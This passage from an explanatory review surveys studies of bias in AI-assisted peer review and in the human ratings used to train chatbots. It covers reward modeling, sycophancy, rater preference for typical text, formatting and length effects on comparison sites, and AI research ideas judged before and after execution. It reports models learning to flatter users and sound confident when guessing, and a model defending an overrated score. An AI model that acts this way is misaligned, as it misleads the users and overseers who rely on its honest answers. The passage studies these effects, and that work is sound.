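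The better explanation is that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group of submissions and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited from this leniency more often. The team also had GPT-4o, an older model, write reviews alone, and it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. If a reviewer gives every paper a 6.5, papers that people rate 4 gain 2.5 points and papers that people rate 6 gain half a point, whether or not AI helped write them.

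*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by models than to matched papers written by people. Human annotators then compared the 15 pairs in which the models' scores most favored the AI-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The annotators often disagreed with the models' strongest preferences, but this was a small sample of extreme cases.

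### Novel work

The evidence on novelty is much thinner. A direct test would vary a paper's novelty while keeping its quality the same, or add and remove the author's claims to be first. The available studies mostly compare models' verdicts on different ideas with people's.

In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), several leading models rated the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 5. They gave mostly 3s and 4s, and avoided calling any idea "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also found that models favored middle scores, even though their reasons often resembled those of human reviewers. Such a judge overrates derivative ideas and underrates very original ones without having a bias against novelty. By contrast, the human reviewers in the medical school's grant competition seemed to give the most novel proposals lower scores overall.

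Systems built for reviewing differ in how often they call a paper's contribution novel. *PRISM* (2026) found that, among reviews that discussed novelty, 83% of those by the system SEA called the contribution novel, compared with 62% of those by human reviewers and 41% of those by another system, DeepReview. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes models' verdicts on novelty as unstable, which is another reason not to expect all models to share one bias.

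There is weak evidence that a model praises novelty more when it overrates a paper. When Preiss and Yang told a model that human reviewers had given a lower score to a paper it had overrated, it sometimes kept its high score. Its new review then tended to describe the paper as novel or world-leading slightly more than before, while reviews with a corrected score did so less. But the model may just have been justifying a score it would have given anyway. Its reviews of overrated papers also left out most of the weaknesses that the human experts had noticed.

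## Studies of people who rate AI output

Companies that build chatbots ask people to judge the models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. If many raters share a bias, it can show up in the model's answers to everyone, whereas a peer reviewer's bias affects only the papers they review.

### How a choice becomes a habit

A rater usually sees two answers to the same question side by side and picks the better one. Some projects also ask how much better it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 such comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before only 68% of the time.

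Developers commonly convert these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A program called a reward model learns to predict the score of any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

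new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. If raters pick a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, the flattering answer's score is 0.20 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to flatter half the time will do so 88% of the time. Real training may increase flattery much less than this, but collecting more votes wouldn't correct a bias that the raters share.

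### Whether raters know who wrote the text

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested the effect of an AI label with 30 retellings of the same story by the French writer Raymond Queneau, each in a different style. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each style, and 556 people chose which of the two passages matched the style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

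| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People chose the same passages 13.7 percentage points more often when they thought a human had written them. This resembles status bias in peer review, and some of the effect may be status bias itself, because the human label also named Queneau. Haverals and Martin got similar results with neutral labels, but they tested those labels only on the AI models.

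Labels matter less in some other experiments. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) had 254 people read a very short story labeled as human-written, AI-written or neither, and found no systematic difference in their average ratings. Readers assumed that a human author had spent far longer on the story, and those who assumed more effort enjoyed it more. Each participant judged one story, whereas Haverals and Martin's participants chose between two, which makes slight preferences easier to detect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice, however it was labeled. The label could have had some effect, but not enough to reverse that preference.

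Comparison sites avoid the problem by hiding names, as double-blind review does. On Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and learn the models' names only after voting (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026, *What Wins a Vote?*). In 19% of the votes studied, however, the visitor had picked the two models, and so knew which models were being compared but not which had written each answer. Regular visitors might also recognize a model by its style, as ecologists recognized authors by their methods.

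It is unclear how much seeing model names would affect people's ratings. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false model names sharply changed which texts won, but the judges were chatbots. There seems to be no similar experiment on people.

### Answers that agree with the rater

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Chatbots may have learned this from raters who preferred answers they agreed with, as the behaviorist reviewers in Mahoney's study preferred results that supported behaviorism.

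*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict which ones raters chose in comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen, though truthful answers also had an advantage.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the Anthropic data and added two other collections. They had a language model grade how far each answer endorsed the user's view.

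| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is good judgment, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap between the first and last columns was 14 or 15 points in the first two collections and 4 in the third.

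Mistaken claims are a better test of whether raters prefer agreement. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, raters at Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points and Anthropic's raters favored it by 3, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The preference therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they have to do. Anthropic's raters, for example, had to choose as if they had written the request, so the opinion an answer agreed with may not have been their own.

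These comparisons can't rule out that the agreeable answers were better in other ways. Experiments that vary a chatbot's agreeableness test its effect more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and a highly sycophantic one 4.47.

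In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would rather keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Asking raters which answer they prefer may therefore produce a different result from asking which is more useful. Authors at NeurIPS similarly favored positive reviews of their own papers.

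It is less certain how much of this preference reaches the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge instead of human raters. The model's rate of endorsing claims it should have challenged was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down.

### A preference for typical text

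Ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times and it may tell the same one every time. Zhang and colleagues trace this partly to raters who prefer familiar text. They used a dataset called HelpSteer, in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness. To measure how typical each answer was, they calculated how probable it was according to a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on ratings. They then fitted this equation:

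score = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text)

A positive α means that raters favor typical text. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Putting this score into the earlier formula for training gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, those rates become 78%, 17% and 5% after training. The estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

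Models can still produce less typical jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers and the probability of each, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Raters' preference for predictable answers is the closest counterpart to the novelty penalty, and the evidence for it has a similar weakness. When two answers are equally correct, the more predictable one can be easier to read, so raters may have been rewarding clarity. Unusual wording is also different from an unusual idea. On Compar:IA, by contrast, answers with a more varied vocabulary won more votes.

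Other evidence suggests that raters are only partly responsible for repetitive AI output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that models stay diverse while they learn to imitate example answers and become repetitive when developers train them on preferences. But it also cites researchers who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can make a model either too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

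Scientists show a related preference when they rate AI's ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had models propose hypotheses about puzzles from 5,259 scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, though they had some reason to trust these, since they had usually worked on similar ideas already. They also cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was novel, but novelty still counted in its favor. Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings, and it predicted the scientists' preferences better than leading AI judges did. A system that used this reward model to choose research topics would also favor familiar, plausible hypotheses.

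### Length, formatting and confidence

Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA to measure how presentation affects an answer's chances of winning. For each feature, the table shows the advantage of an answer that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation. All the figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Also adjusted for | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of beating an otherwise equal answer |
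|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | nothing else | 27% | 56% |
| Bold text | other formatting | 19% | 54% |
| Bold text | other formatting, length and language | 11% | 53% |
| Varied vocabulary | formatting, length and other language features | 17% | 54% |

Length raised the odds by about 8%. These effects are small for a single vote but can matter when ranking similar models. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one that used a lot of formatting fell 48 places.

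The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that it agreed better with tests of the models' abilities. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings can make it easier to follow, so adjusting for length and headings may remove real quality along with the bias. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The site's 2024 estimate implies that a standard increase in relative length raised the odds of winning by 28%. This figure is not directly comparable with the French one, which uses the absolute difference in length.

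The best evidence that length itself impresses people is Goldberg and colleagues' trial of padded reviews.

Raters may also reward confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people working on a joint task with an AI accepted 59% of its wrong answers when it stated them plainly and 34% when it hedged them. They also thought the hedged answers were less likely to be correct, which was appropriate. But if raters always mark down hedging, training will teach a model to sound sure even when it is guessing.

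The wording of a hedge also matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered people's confidence in an answer, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. Neither experiment asked people which answer they preferred, so any effect on preference ratings is a guess.

### Research ideas before and after the work

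Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose language model research projects on the same topics. They used another language model to give all the proposals the same style, after which experts could no longer tell the two kinds apart. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the proposals blind. They rated the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty on a 10-point scale, and the human ideas 4.84.

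The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). This is the opposite of a novelty penalty, although a reviewer who likes an idea may score it higher on everything. Reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, where guessing would give 50%. The human ideas were not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers came up with theirs on the spot.

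In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 other researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which a new group of experts reviewed blind.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
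| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and finished behind the human ideas on every measure. With only 19 human and 24 AI projects, those final gaps could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is much less likely to be.

The researchers who did the work changed only details of the experiments. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned study of human participants with an automatic test, but excluding those six projects did not change the result.

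The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to understand, because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an idea doesn't become less original when someone tries it. The second group may have recognized old work more easily in a finished paper, or poor results may have lowered their opinion of the rest of it. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) offers some support for the first explanation. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to look specifically for earlier sources of 50 AI-generated research documents, and the experts judged that 24% were paraphrases or had borrowed heavily.

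The first scores were also poor predictors for individual ideas. Novelty scores from before and after the work were almost uncorrelated for both human and AI ideas, although with so few projects the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4. The AI ideas came from a 2024 system, so the study is better evidence about how people rate untested ideas than about what current models can do.

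### Nationality and competition

Reviewers tend to favor authors from their own country, but there seems to be no direct test of whether raters favor chatbots from theirs. The closest study is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. Participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese began with less of the kind of trust one has in a person, but its arguments moved them just as much. They did not rate the quality of its answers. A direct test would have people in several countries rate the same answers under different national labels.

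The effect of competition is also unknown. Most raters have no answer of their own in the contest, so they lack the motive of a reviewer who has submitted a paper to the same conference. The nearest equivalent would be an AI company's employees recognizing its model on a comparison site and voting for it. *RSI Arena* counts only votes that pass certain checks, but nobody seems to have measured how often employees vote this way.
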